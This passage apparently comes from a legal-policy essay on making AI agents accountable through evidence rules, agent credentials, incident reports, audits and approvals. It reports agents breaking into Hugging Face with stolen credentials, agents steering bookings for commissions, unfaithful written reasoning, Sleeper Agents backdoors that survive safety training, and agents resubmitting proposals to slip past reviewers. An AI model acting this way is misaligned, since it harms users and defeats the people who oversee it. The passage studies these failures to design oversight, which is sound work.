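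The trust rule works because a trustee already has a duty to keep accounts. Legislators would need to give providers a similar duty, as the proposed AI AGENT Act would. Otherwise, an American claimant would probably have to rely on the weaker ordinary rules about lost evidence. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable only if the party that lost it intended to deprive the other side of it. The claimant would again have to prove a state of mind, which a strict loyalty rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

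An automatic presumption could be hard on an honest provider. If a server failure destroyed the logs of 10,000 bookings and users claimed $120 for each, the provider would owe $1.2 million even if its choices had been good. A court could limit this by asking each user for some sign of a problem, such as a price well above that of similar hotels nearby. The provider would still have a strong reason to keep a second copy of its logs.

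### Logs, identifiers and incident reports

Kolt discusses three ways to make AI agents' activity more visible: identifiers that show when an agent is involved, real-time surveillance, and logs of what each agent has done. Of these, identifiers do the most to prevent bad acts.

At present, an agent usually logs in with the passwords or other credentials its user has given it, so her bank can't tell the agent from the user. If she has allowed it to spend $800 on hotels and it asks the bank to transfer $3,000, the bank can't know that it has gone too far. Genasci Smith and colleagues want each agent to carry a credential that lets the bank check who the user is, which company operates the agent, and what the user has authorised the agent to do. The bank could then refuse the transfer. The credential would expire after the task, and the user could cancel it at any time.

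It would also help afterwards, because a bank's record would connect the request to a particular company. Hugging Face had no such record to show whose agents had broken into its systems.

The necessary standards do not exist yet. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on agent standards, whose first paper is about whether existing login systems could be extended to AI agents. Warner's proposed law would have NIST develop the standards, but Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that it would not require providers to use them. They also note that authorisation is still optional in a widely used protocol for connecting agents to outside tools. Smartphone apps could likewise copy large amounts of personal data for years before privacy scandals and regulators pushed Apple and Google to give users more control.

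Identifiers can fail because an agent may use someone else's. OpenAI's agents, for example, entered Hugging Face with stolen credentials. A credential that expires within an hour limits this danger but doesn't remove it.

Logging also has to continue when one agent passes a task to another. Kolt notes that some AI agents can create further agents, and asks whether these should report only to the agent that created them or also to the user. If only the first agent keeps a log, the record of a bad hotel booking may show only that it delegated the task. Traditional agency law generally lets an agent appoint a subagent only if he reasonably believes that his principal agrees, or in an emergency. A simple equivalent for AI agents would be to let them delegate only to agents that keep the same kind of logs and have credentials no broader than their own.

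Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to make providers of consumer agents tell the FTC about unauthorised actions, financial damage, and major harmful departures from a user's instructions, with shorter deadlines for more serious cases. Because these reports would combine information from many users, they could expose some structuring that no single user would notice. If two shopping agents bought from each other's providers at high prices, as in the earlier example, a regulator with reports from both companies might see the exchange.

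However, a provider has little reason to report steering that it intended, since it would have to tell the FTC, for example, that its own agent had booked a partner's hotel for the commission. It has more reason to report an agent that deletes a user's emails or keeps choosing non-refundable rooms, because it gains nothing from either and may want help fixing the problem. Reporting therefore works best for unwanted behaviour that an agent picked up in training, which is where a no-profit rule is weakest. Even then, someone at the company has to notice the behaviour. Anthropic held the records of one break-in for months before looking for it.

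Detailed logs also create a privacy problem. A complete record of what an agent has done for someone may reveal that person's health, debts and immigration status. Genasci Smith and colleagues would limit how providers use such data. Those limits would need an exception for logs that investigators might want, along with rules on who could read them.

### What an outside auditor could find

An auditor can look for evidence that a booking log doesn't contain. In the earlier example, a provider scored its agent on how many bookings users kept, and the agent learned to prefer non-refundable rooms. The booking log would show which rooms the agent chose, but only the training records would show the scoring system that probably caused the problem.

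Outsiders seldom see such records. Kolt says that people outside the leading companies know little about how these systems are designed and tested, and cannot examine the training data for the main models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. He discusses a proposal to give auditors access to a model's code and training data. An auditor with that access might find the scoring system before the provider released the agent, and so before any customer lost $600 on a room she couldn't cancel.

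METR's reviewers reached OpenAI's offices after the break-in at Hugging Face, so they could explain the harm but not prevent it. An evaluator working permanently inside a company could raise concerns while a model was still in training, though only someone with the power to delay its release could be sure of stopping the harm. A permanent evaluator may also come to depend on the goodwill of the people they evaluate. METR acknowledged a similar concern after only six days at OpenAI.

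Financial law reduces this dependence by giving a regulator a say over the auditor. Under the British rules that Djankov and colleagues describe, the adviser who reviewed a conflicted deal had to be acceptable to the stock market regulator. The 1940 Act lets the SEC decide who inspects a fund's assets. A regulator could similarly approve AI providers' auditors and set the minimum access those auditors must have.

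Audits can expose structuring too, because an auditor can compare thousands of transactions. But many frauds at Arthur Andersen's clients went undetected for years despite audits. Auditors usually examine a sample and rely on what the company gives them, so a company can hide a commission by leaving the agreement out of the files.

### Are AI agents easier to inspect than people?

Programmers can make an AI agent record everything it does, which no family can expect of a trustee. Kolt suggests that in some ways this makes AI agents more transparent than people. He cites *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (2019), in which Bryan Casey argues that modern machines record accidents in enough detail to show who was at fault.

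An AI agent's developer can also read the reasoning the agent writes as it works, and can rerun the agent under different conditions, as Anthropic did. Suppose an auditor gives copies of a booking agent 1,000 requests in which one hotel pays the provider a commission, then repeats the requests, removing only the commission. If the agent chooses that hotel 600 times with the commission and 350 times without it, the commission very probably caused the difference, whatever explanation the agent gives. This test wouldn't work as well on a human trustee, who would remember the first offer and guess the purpose of the second.

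For commercial conflicts, this is an advantage because a strict rule requires proof only of the booking and the commission. That proof could be easier to get than in many cases involving human fiduciaries, if the user or a regulator can obtain the records.

The advantage is smaller when the concern is the agent's goal. Casey's argument suits a car crash because a court mainly needs to know what the car did, such as its speed and whether it braked. A log of a hotel booking is just as accurate, but it doesn't show whether the agent made a mistake or acted on a learned preference. Many bookings may reveal a preference, as in the auditor's experiment, but a single irreversible act provides no pattern to study.

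The agent's written reasoning doesn't settle the question either, because it may not describe what produced the choice. Kolt cites a 2023 experiment by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who gave language models sample multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Those models are now old, but the experiment shows that reasoning can look complete while omitting the real influence. A booking agent could likewise praise a hotel's quiet rooms when it chose the hotel because its training had taught it to favour partners. Other researchers Kolt cites warn that written reasoning may also become too long for anyone to read.

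Copying and testing have a similar limit. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which Kolt also cites, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave deceptively. Some wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 but inserted security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. The researchers could measure it because they had created it and knew what triggered it. An auditor who didn't know about the trigger might run thousands of tests set in 2023 and find nothing wrong.

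### Approvers who cannot judge the work

Prior approval also depends on the approver being able to tell a good proposal from a bad one, which is difficult when the proposal comes from an expert. Kolt quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who observed that because people choose agents for their specialised knowledge, "the principal can never hope completely to check the agent's performance".

Djankov and colleagues thought advance disclosure might work in cases like the truck deal because newspapers criticised bad deals and large outside investors opposed them, not because small shareholders were sophisticated. A user asked on her phone to approve a purchase has no newspapers or large investors to help her. Asking her about everything would also defeat the purpose of having an agent, which is why Genasci Smith and colleagues limit their consent requirement to high-stakes actions.

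A capable agent might also learn what a reviewer will accept. Suppose a reviewer rejects 90% of bad proposals, but the agent can revise and resubmit them without penalty. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of approval, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of ten versions gets through. This is a form of structuring in which the agent exploits the reviewer's habits rather than a rule's wording. The reviewer could treat repeated rejections as a reason to suspend the agent.

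Other AI systems could do some of the checking, and could keep up with an agent that makes hundreds of decisions an hour. FedEx, for example, has organised its AI agents into managers, auditors and workers, according to Genasci Smith and colleagues. But Kolt warns that people may rely more on agents because other AI systems monitor them, so a failure in the monitoring could do more damage than if nobody had trusted it.

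A strict loyalty rule makes an approver's job much easier. An approver may be unable to judge whether a complicated investment is wise or whether one hotel is better than another, but it can far more easily check whether the agent's provider owns the seller or receives a commission from it. A payment company could do this automatically by comparing each seller with a list of the provider's partners and blocking any match until the user agreed. It could do so before any money moved and without understanding the agent's reasoning. The list would have to be accurate, however, and a provider that wanted to steer its users could leave a partner off it.
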